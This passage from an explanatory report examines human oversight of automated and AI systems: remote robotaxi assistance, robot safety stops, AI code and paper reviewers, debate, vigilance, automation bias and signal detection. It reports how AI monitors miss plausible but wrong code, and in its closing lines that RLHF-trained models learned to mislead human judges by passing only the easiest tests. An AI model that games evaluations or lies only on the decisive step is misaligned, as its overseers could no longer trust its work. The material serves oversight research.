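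This arrangement has the best staffing ratio but demands the most attention. Supervising also tends to get harder as the car improves, because people watch a system less closely when it rarely fails.

A driverless robotaxi can contact a remote worker when it can't determine how to proceed. Waymo reports in *Advice, not control* (2026) that about 70 such workers are on duty worldwide at any time. They work from Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines and give advice but don't steer, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Some US staff can prompt a stopped car to move out of a traffic lane at 2 mph, but Waymo says they have done so only in training.

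Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* compares the 70 agents with a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent, and concludes that the cars handle the vast majority of situations themselves. For years, Chinese regulators required roughly one remote operator for every three vehicles.

The ratio supports that conclusion, because if each worker helps one car at a time, at most 2.3% of the fleet can be getting help at any moment. But it doesn't show how often the cars need help. If each request takes 20 seconds, 70 people could answer 12,600 an hour, or one from every car about every 14 minutes. Seven companies refused to tell US Senator Edward J. Markey's office how often their cars need help, according to the office's report *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

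The companies were more open about delays in the connection. Waymo's median one-way delay is 150 milliseconds for US staff and 250 milliseconds for staff abroad. May Mobility's worst case is 500 milliseconds. At 45 mph, a car travels about 10 metres during a half-second round trip, and the worker also needs time to look at the scene and answer. These delays hardly matter when staff are advising a stopped car, but they matter much more when someone is driving remotely. Tesla told the senator's office that its staff can drive its cars remotely at up to 10 mph.

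All seven companies said that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, wrote in a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that its system acts on a suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so. But the NTSB found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote worker gave the car incorrect information. The senator's office asks whether a slow connection or unfamiliarity with US road rules played a part, but doesn't establish that either did. A car can check advice only against what its own software recognises, and it may request help because that software is uncertain.

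Official figures are scarcer for warehouse and humanoid robots. A wheeled warehouse robot can usually stop and wait without much danger, so one person can look after several. Humanoid robots may need far more attention. When 1X began taking orders for its household robot NEO in October 2025, it offered remote staff to guide the robot through chores it hadn't learned. A robot guided this way may look independent to someone in the room, but if a person has to control every movement, it can't be left alone at all (a neglect time of zero) and that person can run only one robot (a fan-out of one).

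### Protections that don't wait for a person

Engineers can build in automatic protections for situations where people react too slowly. A *protective stop* halts a robot when a sensor detects someone too close. Suppose a person walks towards a robot arm at 1.6 metres per second, a speed that safety standards commonly assume, while the arm moves towards them at 1 metre per second. The sensor and controller take 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm takes another 0.4 seconds to stop. In that half-second the person walks 0.8 metres and the arm moves 0.3 metres as it slows down, so the sensor has to detect the person when they are at least 1.1 metres from the arm, plus a margin for sensor error.

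If a supervisor had to press the button instead and took two seconds to react, the distance would be about 6 metres. Few workplaces have that much room around every robot.

*Force and speed limits* reduce the harm if contact happens anyway. Halving a robot's speed cuts the energy of its movement to a quarter. ISO/TS 15066, the international specification for robots that share a workspace with people, sets separate limits for different parts of the body, such as 65 newtons of sustained force on the face and 140 on the hand. These limits can't make every task safe, since a robot holding a knife can injure someone with very little force.

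A *safe default state* is what a machine does when it can't continue or loses contact with its supervisor. For robotaxis this is the *minimal risk condition*, which usually means pulling over and stopping. If the supervisor doesn't respond, the result is a delay instead of a crash, provided the car detects that it needs help. The Tempe car had a poor default because it kept going while its software repeatedly reclassified what was ahead.

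Stopping a robot isn't always safe. A car that stops on a railway crossing is in more danger than one that keeps moving, and one that stops in a narrow street may block an ambulance. A robot arm with brakes holds still when its power is cut, but a humanoid falls and may land on the person the shutdown was meant to protect. Its designers need another default, such as having it crouch before it switches off.

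People still have to choose these limits and test them on the machine itself. They also decide when a stopped robot may restart, which requires finding out why it stopped. If someone just presses "resume", the robot may return to the same hazard. When a robot often stops unnecessarily, people are also tempted to weaken the protection, as Uber did when it held back its car's brakes to avoid false alarms. Anyone proposing such a change needs to show what will protect people instead.

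## Using a second AI to help people check

A sensor can detect that someone is too close to a robot arm, but no sensor can detect that a refund function is wrong. When people don't have time to check such outputs thoroughly, they can use a second AI system to help. It can do four different jobs, and each leaves the person with something different to judge:

| **What the second AI does** | **What the person still has to judge** |
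|---|---|
| Points out possible errors | Whether each objection is right, and whether the AI overlooked anything |
| Decides which cases people see | The cases it passes on, and a sample of those it doesn't |
| Argues against another AI | Which side has the better evidence |
| Replaces the human reviewer | Whether the AI is reliable enough, and for which outputs |

The jobs differ most in what happens when the second AI misses an error. If its job is to point out errors, the person may still find the one it missed. If it sorts the cases, a person may never look at that output. If it replaces the human reviewer, as one software company allows, the output goes straight into use.

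### Two checkers with the same blind spot

A second checker is useful only if it catches errors the first misses. Suppose two checkers each miss 20 of 100 wrong outputs, and people reject any output that either one flags. If the checkers' errors are independent, the second misses 20% of the 20 that got past the first, so 4 wrong outputs remain. If both checkers miss the same 20, all 20 remain.

Either way, the pair will probably reject more good work than one checker. If each wrongly rejects 10% of correct outputs and their errors are independent, together they reject 19%.

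A different model may miss the same errors, because models learn from much of the same text and some errors are hard for any reader to spot. In Zietsman's experiment, models from different companies all missed the error in the diagnosis codes. A different kind of evidence, such as the result of running the program, is often better than another model's opinion.

### AI reviewers and plausible but wrong code

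*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured how often AI reviewers accept code that only looks right. The study used 90 changes that coding agents had written for Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 had passed the tests in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. After applying stricter tests and rechecking every label, the researchers classed 55 changes as wrong and 35 as correct.

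Three of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models reviewed every change at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work a model does before it answers. They could read the project's code and run their own tests, but they couldn't see the stricter tests or the official fix. These are six of the nine combinations:

| **Reviewer** | **Wrong changes accepted (of 55)** | **Correct changes rejected (of 35)** | **Average cost per review** |
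|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, low effort | 37 | 2 | 4.4 cents |
| Opus, medium effort | 26 | 2 | 9.5 cents |
| Opus, high effort | 25 | 2 | 12 cents |
| Sonnet, high effort | 27 | 3 | 4.7 cents |
| Haiku, low effort | 43 | 2 | 0.2 cents |
| Haiku, high effort | 28 | 4 | 0.8 cents |

Even the best reviewer accepted 45% of the wrong changes, and the worst accepted 78%. If one in six incoming changes is wrong, 83% are correct before review, compared with 91% of those that Opus accepts at medium effort. That improvement is cheap, but about one in 11 accepted changes is still wrong.

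Adding a second AI reviewer would have helped less than if the two models' errors had been independent. Opus at medium effort missed 26 wrong changes and Haiku at high effort missed 28. With independent errors, they would have had about 13 misses in common. They had 21, so adding Haiku to Opus would have caught only five more wrong changes. Shen and colleagues found that the chance of catching an error depended much more on the change under review than on the model and effort setting, so the overlap may not be mainly due to both models coming from Anthropic.

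Across all nine combinations, the models accepted a wrong change 290 times, and in 111 of those reviews their comments described the defect. Overall, their comments described the defect in 52% of the reviews of wrong changes, but they rejected the change in only 41%. A person who reads the comments could therefore catch errors that an automatic gate would let through, but would also have to read many comments about things that don't matter.

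Some of these acceptances may have been reasonable. An AI model examined the labels and judged that, for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request may not require the behaviour that the stricter test checks. It found only six where the request clearly required that behaviour, and Opus at medium effort accepted one of them. Six cases are too few to establish a detection rate, and no person has checked the model's classification. Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, a company whose software uses this kind of automatic gate, though the results are unfavourable to such gates.

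### Strict reviewers and lenient ones

A reviewer that rarely misses an error may achieve this by rejecting a lot of good work. Zhou (2026) tested this in *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance*, using software for analysing data from an X-ray telescope. A coding agent writes each new tool, automatic checks test it, and an AI model from a different company reviews it. A scientist then decides whether to add the tool to the trusted collection.

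Zhou planted 65 defects. In some, the code flipped the sign of an angle or confused degrees with radians. Others used made-up values or came with tests that couldn't fail. The automatic checks stopped 18 of the defects, and the remaining 47 went to the AI reviewer. Zhou also submitted 69 sound changes and compared eight models as the reviewer. The models caught between 31 and 46 of the defects and rejected between 0 and 40 of the sound changes.

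Zhou chose OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which caught the most defects (46) but also rejected the most sound changes (40). Whether that is a good choice depends on how common defects are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. If 5% of 1,000 changes were defective, then at the rates Zhou measured, the model would catch 49 of the 50 defects but also reject about 551 of the 950 sound changes. Only 8% of its rejections would be of defective code.

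An imaginary lenient reviewer catches 31 of every 47 defects and never rejects a sound change. The strict reviewer catches 16 more defects among the 1,000 changes but raises 551 false alarms. It is the better choice only if a missed defect is at least 35 times as bad as a false alarm. That could easily be true of an error in a published scientific result, but probably not of a typo on a help page.

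Some of these rejections were also more reasonable than the term "false alarm" suggests. The three OpenAI models rejected sound changes 113 times, and each time they judged the tests inadequate. Zhou found that most of their objections were about real weaknesses in the tests or the code, although nobody had planted a defect there.

An AI reviewer can also give different verdicts on the same code. GPT-5.6 Sol approved code with a planted defect, then rejected the same code in two later runs. OpenAI's models also gave inconsistent verdicts on repeated submissions of one sound change. Submitting the same code several times is therefore an easy way to learn how far to trust a single verdict.

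The wording of its prompt can also make a reviewer stricter. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), an older open model, LLaMA-3.3-70B, judged research proposals that experts had also rated. With the standard prompt, it recognised 5% of the unsound proposals and all of the sound ones. With a more aggressive prompt, it recognised 56% of the unsound proposals and 74% of the sound ones. A team that changes its reviewer's prompt therefore needs to measure both rates again.

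An AI reviewer can't catch errors in work it is never shown. In Zhou's project, a person reported an old indexing error in human-written code. The error dropped the data from one of the telescope's three detectors. The AI reviewer had been examining new changes, and this code was already in the trusted collection.

### What scientists thought of AI reviews

Research papers have no planted defects, so people have to judge each criticism themselves. Kim, Yoon and colleagues recruited 45 scientists to do this for 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals (*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, 2026). The scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms, some from the journals' human reviewers and some from three AI models. They rated whether each criticism was correct, important and supported by enough evidence.

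| **Reviewer** | **Criticisms that were correct** | **Correct, significant and well supported** |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Worst human reviewer of each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AI models made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewers, but a larger share of their correct ones were important. Only GPT-5.2's lead in the last column is statistically significant. The models could make at most five criticisms per paper, while human reviews averaged almost nine. Kim and colleagues regard this limit as a stricter standard for the AI, but it may also have helped the models, since a reviewer limited to five criticisms has less room for trivial ones.

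About a quarter of the AI criticisms raised something that no human reviewer had mentioned, and the scientists judged 82% of these to be correct. But the AI reviewers often repeated each other, even though the three models came from different companies. When the researchers paired criticisms of the same paper by different reviewers, 21% of the pairs from two AI models made the same point, compared with 3% of the pairs from two people. A journal that replaced all its human reviewers with AI would therefore lose much of the variety that makes several reviewers worthwhile, but it would lose little by replacing only one.

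The three models together commented on the same parts of a paper as the human reviewers 83% of the time, but made the same criticism only 46% of the time. They often lacked knowledge of a small field's usual methods, lost track of material spread over several files, or treated minor problems as serious. An editor who knows the field has to recognise these mistakes. The models date from late 2025, and newer ones may make fewer such mistakes.

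In 2024, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI had people filter an AI's criticisms. They trained a model called CriticGPT to criticise code written by ChatGPT, using examples in which people had planted bugs and described them. CriticGPT caught more bugs than the human reviewers OpenAI had hired, but it also described problems that didn't exist. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

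### Letting AI decide which cases people see

When an AI model selects cases for human review, an error is caught only if the model selects the case and the person notices the error. Suppose a model picks out 100 of 1,000 code changes for a person to read, and these include 80% of the faulty changes. If the person catches 40% of the faulty changes they read, the two together catch 0.8 × 0.4, or 32%. The person would have caught 40% by reading all 1,000 changes with the same care, but that would have taken ten times as long. If the person uses some of the time saved to raise their detection rate to 70%, the total rises to 56%.

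Sorting works well in breast cancer screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In a randomised trial of about 106,000 women there, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score. Two radiologists read only the mammograms with the highest scores, and one read the rest. The system also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and caused no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI, though chance could explain that difference. Interim results had shown that AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

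A person still looked at every mammogram, and so could catch a cancer that the AI had given a low score. The trial combined sorting with marking suspicious areas, so its results don't show how much each contributed.

Most AI outputs are much harder to sort than mammograms. A mammogram is a standard image, and the radiologist has one main question to answer about it. Doctors usually learn the answer eventually, from a biopsy or because a cancer appears before the next screening. Developers can therefore train a system on past cases with known outcomes and measure what it misses. A code change, however, can be wrong in many ways, and no one may ever notice a faulty refund total. The kinds of error can also change whenever a team adopts a new coding model.

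A team that uses an AI to sort code changes can get some of the missing evidence by having people thoroughly check a random sample of the changes it cleared.

### Can people judge work they couldn't produce?

Some AI outputs are too difficult for the people who have to check them. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, expects people to be unable to evaluate highly capable AI systems on high-stakes tasks. But people can sometimes judge work they couldn't produce. Anyone can check a completed Sudoku, for example, and developers can train models to write solutions that are easier to follow. Checking is difficult when the person has to rely on an adviser who knows more and may be lying.

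In 2023, members of the online forum LessWrong began testing this with chess. A weak player faces a stronger opponent and gets advice from three experts who are better than both players. One expert wants the weak player to win and two want the weak player to lose, but all three claim to be honest. The task is hard because the weak player must decide whom to trust while knowing less about chess than any of the experts. The participants played only a few informal games, too few to measure how often a weak player can succeed.

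The weak player can't take a majority vote, because the two dishonest experts can agree with each other. The player can check some claims alone. If an expert warns that a move loses the queen in two turns, the player can work through those turns on the board, but there is no practical way for the player to check a claim that a move will weaken the king's position 20 turns later.

The player also has to resist bad advice repeatedly. Someone who recognises it 95% of the time has about a 13% chance of rejecting it 40 times in a row (0.95⁴⁰). One bad move doesn't always lose the game, and an expert who suggests an obvious blunder gives themselves away. But a dishonest expert can give good advice for most of the game and lie only on the move that matters most.

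### Making the advisers argue

In *debate*, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person chooses between them. Each system has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, so the person would only need to recognise a flaw once it had been pointed out. Irving and colleagues at OpenAI proposed this in 2018, hoping that it would be harder to tell a convincing lie than to refute one.

Early experiments with people had mixed results. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that reading short arguments for both sides didn't help people answer hard questions about a text. In 2023, Michael and colleagues had people debate questions about a long story that the judge hadn't read. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after hearing from a single expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time. In 2024, Khan and colleagues used AI debaters on similar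 questions. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they answered without the story or a debate.

In the two more successful studies, the debaters could quote the story and the judge could see that the quotations were genuine. The judges lacked information but could easily understand it once they had it. A weak chess player, by contrast, can see the whole board but has trouble knowing what it means. In another 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues used weaker AI models as judges. Debate helped these judges when only the debaters had the text, but the results were mixed when debaters and judges had the same information. Debate therefore looks most promising when each disagreement can be reduced to something the judge can check, such as a quotation or a short calculation.

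### When even experts disagree

Judging which research is worth doing is even harder, because there are no known correct answers to check against. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could at least predict how experienced researchers would judge proposals. An AI model wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four reading each proposal. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

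The researchers often disagreed. When one of them preferred one of two proposals on the same topic, researchers from the other pair agreed only 53% of the time before the discussions, barely above chance. Agreement reached 68% when Baig and colleagues used only revised scores that the researcher felt strongly confident about. For the final test, they also required the two proposals' scores to differ by at least two points, which left 92 pairs of proposals.

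On these pairs, other researchers matched the expert labels an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched them 60% of the time. Most of the others did about as well as guessing, even Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

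The 77% comes from pairs chosen because one researcher had a strong preference, so people would probably agree less on ordinary proposals. It also measures only agreement, and the experts may agree on a proposal that turns out badly. On the forum where the researchers announced *TASTE*, one reader objected that neither the people nor the models could evaluate the proposals carefully, because the people had only about ten minutes per proposal and the models used little computation.

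Some of the models' mistakes are easy to test for. When Baig and colleagues showed models the same two proposals in the opposite order, the models changed their estimated chance that one was better by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing that question improved their accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. A person who uses a model to compare two options can run the comparison in both orders and ignore the verdict if it changes.

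Models can do much better when an experiment can answer the question. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods to reduce faults such as deception in other models. The agents' best methods scored better on benchmarks than those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. People can use benchmarks to see which method scores best, but they still have to decide whether the benchmark measures the fault they care about.

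## Why attentive reviewers still miss errors

Even with a second AI to help, a person usually has to decide whether to accept an output. People who look carefully and feel sure of their decision still miss errors. Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, which supplied the refund function, shows in detail how this happens because they recorded what each volunteer did before handing off the code.

### Thirty-six programmers and 71 silent defects

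The 36 volunteers were between 19 and 35 years old, and most rated their Python skills as intermediate. Each did six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two of them, had a silent defect in two, and visibly failed the required checks in the other two. Volunteers could read, edit and run the code, and ask the agent questions. After three tasks, one of each kind, the researchers showed them how their solutions had performed, and they then did the other three.

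The volunteers resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects. Their success rate rose from 27.8% in the first round (10 of 36) to 51.4% in the second (18 of 35), and seeing their results probably helped. One volunteer, who had felt sure of all three solutions, learned that one had failed and suspected that "there might be a trap in the questions". But every volunteer saw their results, so there was no comparison group, and practice may explain some of the improvement.

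The volunteers' confidence was almost useless as a sign that they had missed a defect. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence fell only slightly after they saw their results, from 4.17 to 4.09.

The volunteers' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but only when compared with the same person's ratings on other tasks. The sixteen volunteers who resolved one silent defect but missed the other rated themselves, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they succeeded.

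The volunteers spent nearly twice as long on the tasks where they resolved the defect. They also spent a larger share of those tasks not typing (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Keyboard activity would therefore have been a misleading measure of their diligence.

Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often used AI agents did no better than people who rarely used them.

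Results varied even more by defect. Nine of 12 volunteers resolved the refund defect, but only one of 12 resolved a defect in a function that merges overlapping classes in the same room. The faulty version also merged a class that ended at 10:00 with one that started at 10:00. To expose this defect, a reviewer has to think of testing back-to-back classes.

### Where the checks went wrong

Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each volunteer got with each silent defect:

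| **What happened** | **Tasks** |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Made only generic checks | 23 |
| Tested a relevant risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |
| Resolved the defect | 28 |

Generic checks were the most common problem, and few failures came from not checking at all. Some volunteers reran the example they had been given, or asked the agent to check its own code without saying what to look for. Rerunning an example that contains no refund doesn't test how the code handles refunds. Others chose a sensible test that happened to miss the defect, such as testing the billing function with a cancelled charge.

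In five tasks, the answer was on the screen but the volunteer misread it. For example, a volunteer checking the billing function might test a charge and an equal refund without realising that the total should be zero.

In the second round, volunteers went beyond the required checks in roughly 91% of tasks, about as often as in the first, but they made better checks. The share who produced evidence of the defect rose from 42% to 57%, and the share who recognised it rose from 31% to 54%.

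### After a visible failure

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but not for long. When a silent defect came straight after a visible failure, volunteers resolved it in 12 of 24 cases (50%). When they did one task with correct code in between, they resolved it in 1 of 11 (9%).

These groups are very small. The 11 tasks came from six people, and one more success would have doubled that group's rate to 18%. If the tasks were independent, the true rates could plausibly be anywhere from 29% to 71% for the first group and from below 1% to 41% for the second. Across the whole experiment, volunteers did about equally well on silent defects that came before a visible failure (39%) and those that came after one (40%). Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive, which seems right.

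If the effect is real, it's a problem for anyone who reviews the work of a good AI system. Most of its outputs are correct, so a reviewer who has just been alarmed by an error will usually see a correct output next.

### Complex code and AI labels

Complex code makes reviewers more likely to accept an incorrect revision. *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) showed this in an experiment with 385 participants. Each participant reviewed a set of changes and decided whether to accept a suggested revision to the code. The researchers varied the code's complexity, whether the revision was correct, and whether its label named a human or an AI as the source. The label made no clear difference, though a small effect could have gone undetected.

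An AI label can change how long people look at code without changing how they read it. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners reviewing four short Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool. Each passage carried the label for some participants and not for others.

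Participants looked at labelled passages for longer. On one 25-line passage, the label added about 15 seconds, or 60%. Several participants also said they had read the labelled code more thoroughly. Shorter eye jumps are a sign of closer reading, but their jumps stayed about the same length. Jump length is an indirect measure, though, since someone who reads the same lines twice reads more thoroughly without making shorter jumps. Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the files but didn't score how many each person found, so it's unclear whether the extra time helped.

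In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 Microsoft engineers reviewed the same four pieces of code. Stating that the author had used AI made no detectable difference to their ratings, but they rated the same code as better, more readable and more secure when the author's title was "Principal" instead of "Level 1". The effect was small, and neither the title nor the AI disclosure changed how many comments they wrote. Nearly all of these engineers used AI to write code themselves, and in earlier studies cited in the paper, reviewers less used to AI rated AI-assisted authors as less competent.

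### Watching for too long

Psychologists studied missed errors long before coding agents existed. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts that in 1943 the British Air Force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its radar operators were missing German submarines.

Mackworth built a clock-like test in which a pointer moved around a dial in equal steps. The person watching had to respond whenever it made a double jump, which happened rarely and at irregular intervals. People noticed fewer of these jumps as time went on, a decline psychologists call the *vigilance decrement*. According to *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance*, the sessions lasted more than two hours, and even highly motivated people found it hard to stay highly attentive.

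People also respond more slowly the longer they watch. *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of this research, describes an experiment in which response times rose during a session of 40 to 50 minutes. Slower responses are dangerous when someone is supervising a robot, even if they notice the problem, because each extra second leaves the robot less time to stop.

Mackworth's result applies more directly to supervisors than to code reviewers. A double jump and a robot's wrong turn on a camera feed are both over in an instant, but a code change stays on the screen, so a tired reviewer can take a break and reread it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes the same distinction about medical scans, which stay visible until the expert moves on. Without a time limit, the reviewer has to decide when to stop looking, and people often stop too soon when errors are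 rare.

### When errors are rare

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people look for tools among other objects in a simulated baggage screening task. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% of the images did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

One explanation is that people learn to give up sooner when nearly every search finds nothing, because stopping early saves time and rarely causes a miss. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* notes that in many of these misses, the person never looked at the target.

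Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies showing this effect in trained radiologists and airport security staff, and says that it has proved hard to reduce. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) point out in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that targets are present in well under 1% of cases in both jobs.

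If reviewers of AI outputs behave in the same way, they will miss a larger share of the errors as the AI improves. The number of missed errors can still fall. With Wolfe's figures, people miss 35 tools when 1,000 images contain 500 of them, and 3 when the images contain 10. But each review becomes worth less, because there are fewer errors to find and reviewers catch a smaller share of them. In the billing example, halving the error rate from 2% to 1% cut the value of a review from $80 to $40. If the detection rate also fell from 0.4 to 0.3, the review would be worth $30.

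Adding reviewers may not help. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) tested people who label data for AI systems. They missed a larger share of the cases they were looking for when those cases were rare. Combining several people's judgements usually reduced errors, but not when individuals missed more than half of the cases.

Suppose three reviewers vote on each output and make independent errors. If each misses 20% of the wrong outputs, the majority misses about 10%, but if each misses 60%, the majority misses about 65%. A team whose reviewers often miss errors would do better to investigate every objection than to take a vote.

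### Relying on the machine to raise the alarm

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published a classic experiment on automation bias in 1999. Volunteers did a simulated flying task that included monitoring instruments. Some had a very reliable but imperfect computer that also monitored the instruments and recommended what to do.

People with the computer missed events that it failed to point out, although the instruments showed these events and people without a computer usually noticed them. They also followed wrong recommendations that contradicted their training and the instruments, which they knew were accurate. In a later experiment by Skitka and colleagues, crews of two were as likely to make these mistakes as people working alone.

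An automatic test can have the same effect on a code reviewer. Dissanayake and colleagues had warned their volunteers about the limits of the required checks, but one volunteer said of those checks and the test cases that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". The checks did not flag the refunds, just as Skitka's computer did not flag some of the instruments.

The bias is hard to avoid because relying on a good aid usually works. If a test suite catches 95% of errors, a person who trusts it completely will be right about most outputs and will have little experience with the errors it misses.

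### The pull of a suggestion

A suggestion can also influence people who do examine the evidence. This effect, called *anchoring*, keeps a person's judgement close to the first answer they see. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues tested how an AI's suggestions affected 27 radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes the experiment in detail.

The radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each on a standard scale of how suspicious it looked. They saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI system, though the researchers had in fact chosen it. The suggestions were always correct for the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them. For the next 40, 12 of the suggestions were wrong. This is how often the radiologists gave the correct rating:

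| **Experience** | **Suggestion correct** | **Suggestion wrong** |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. But the difference between the columns exaggerates the harm, because correct suggestions may have helped some radiologists avoid mistakes. The ratings don't show whether a radiologist looked closely and was drawn towards the suggestion or simply accepted it, so the experiment is as much evidence of automation bias as of anchoring.

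A smaller 2025 study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, had nine readers look for bulges in the brain's blood vessels with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers correctly rated the scan as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 either way. Each group had only three readers, so this doesn't prove that experts are immune to the AI's errors, and Dratsch's results suggest that they aren't.

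Code reviewers nearly always start from a suggestion, which is the proposed code itself. A reviewer who reads the faulty refund function before working out the right total may come to think that leaving out refunds is a reasonable reading of the requirement.

### Unable to see the error, or unwilling to object

A reviewer may miss an error because it looks like correct work, or because it looks slightly wrong but not wrong enough for the reviewer to object. *Signal detection theory* separates these two explanations. In this theory, each output has a score for how wrong it seems to the reviewer, who objects when the score is above a threshold. Wrong outputs score higher on average than correct ones, but the two sets of scores overlap.

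*Discrimination*, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average scores of wrong and correct outputs. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve of the same width, then:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

threshold = −z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(10%) is −1.28. The threshold is measured from the average score of a correct output. Compare three reviewers:

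| **Reviewer** | **Detection rate** | **False-alarm rate** | **d′** | **Threshold** |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | 1.28 |
| B | 40% | 3.7% | 1.53 | 1.79 |
| C | 40% | 10% | 1.03 | 1.28 |

Reviewers B and C miss the same share of errors for different reasons. B can tell correct outputs from errors as well as A but needs stronger evidence before objecting. C objects as readily as A but is worse at telling correct outputs from errors. The detection rate alone can't distinguish B from C, and *Beyond detection rate* criticises research on vigilance for relying heavily on that measure.

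When errors become rare, people seem to raise their threshold for flagging one. As the cases they were looking for became rarer, the data labellers missed more but also raised fewer false alarms, as you'd expect with a higher threshold. Habit may also play a part. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that people can get used to answering "nothing there" and start answering too quickly. Someone who has clicked "approve" 50 times in a row could easily develop the same habit.

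Raising the threshold is sometimes the right decision. Let p be the share of outputs that are wrong, L the loss from a missed error and F the cost of a false alarm. The threshold that costs least on average is:

d′/2 + ln[(1 − p) × F ÷ (p × L)] ÷ d′

With the billing example's costs of $10,000 for a missed error and $300 for a false alarm, a reviewer as good as A should aim for these rates:

| **Outputs that are wrong** | **Detection rate** | **False-alarm rate** |
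|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 53% |
| 2% | 70% | 15% |
| 1% | 52% | 7% |
| 0.1% | 7% | 0.1% |

When only one output in 1,000 is wrong, this reviewer should let most suspicious-looking outputs pass, because nearly all of them are fine. But raising the threshold for flagging outputs because errors are rare, without considering how much damage each error would do, is a mistake. If a missed error cost $1 million instead of $10,000, the best detection rate in the last row would be about 94%. A reviewer with better evidence could also catch more errors without raising more false alarms.

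Most of the failures in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment seem to have come from a lack of evidence. In 34 of the 43 tasks where volunteers failed, they never produced anything that would reveal the defect, so being more willing to object would probably not have helped much. To measure the effects of missing evidence and reluctance to object properly, we would also need to know how often volunteers rejected correct code.

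Doctors in training sometimes reached the right answer and still followed the AI when it was wrong. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation, they classified breast images and recommended what to do next. In 19.4% of the cases where they had classified the image correctly but the AI's estimate was wrong, they still changed the patient's treatment plan to fit the estimate, a mistake that better images would not have prevented.

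### Answers trained to win approval

Researchers chose the errors in the experiments so far, but an AI system's training can also favour errors that people tend to miss. In the experiments mentioned earlier, published as *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues rewarded models for winning approval, using a common training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

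For the programming test, the researchers first watched people check programs and found that they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each one. The researchers therefore rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, then had ten students judge its programs with a limit of ten minutes each.

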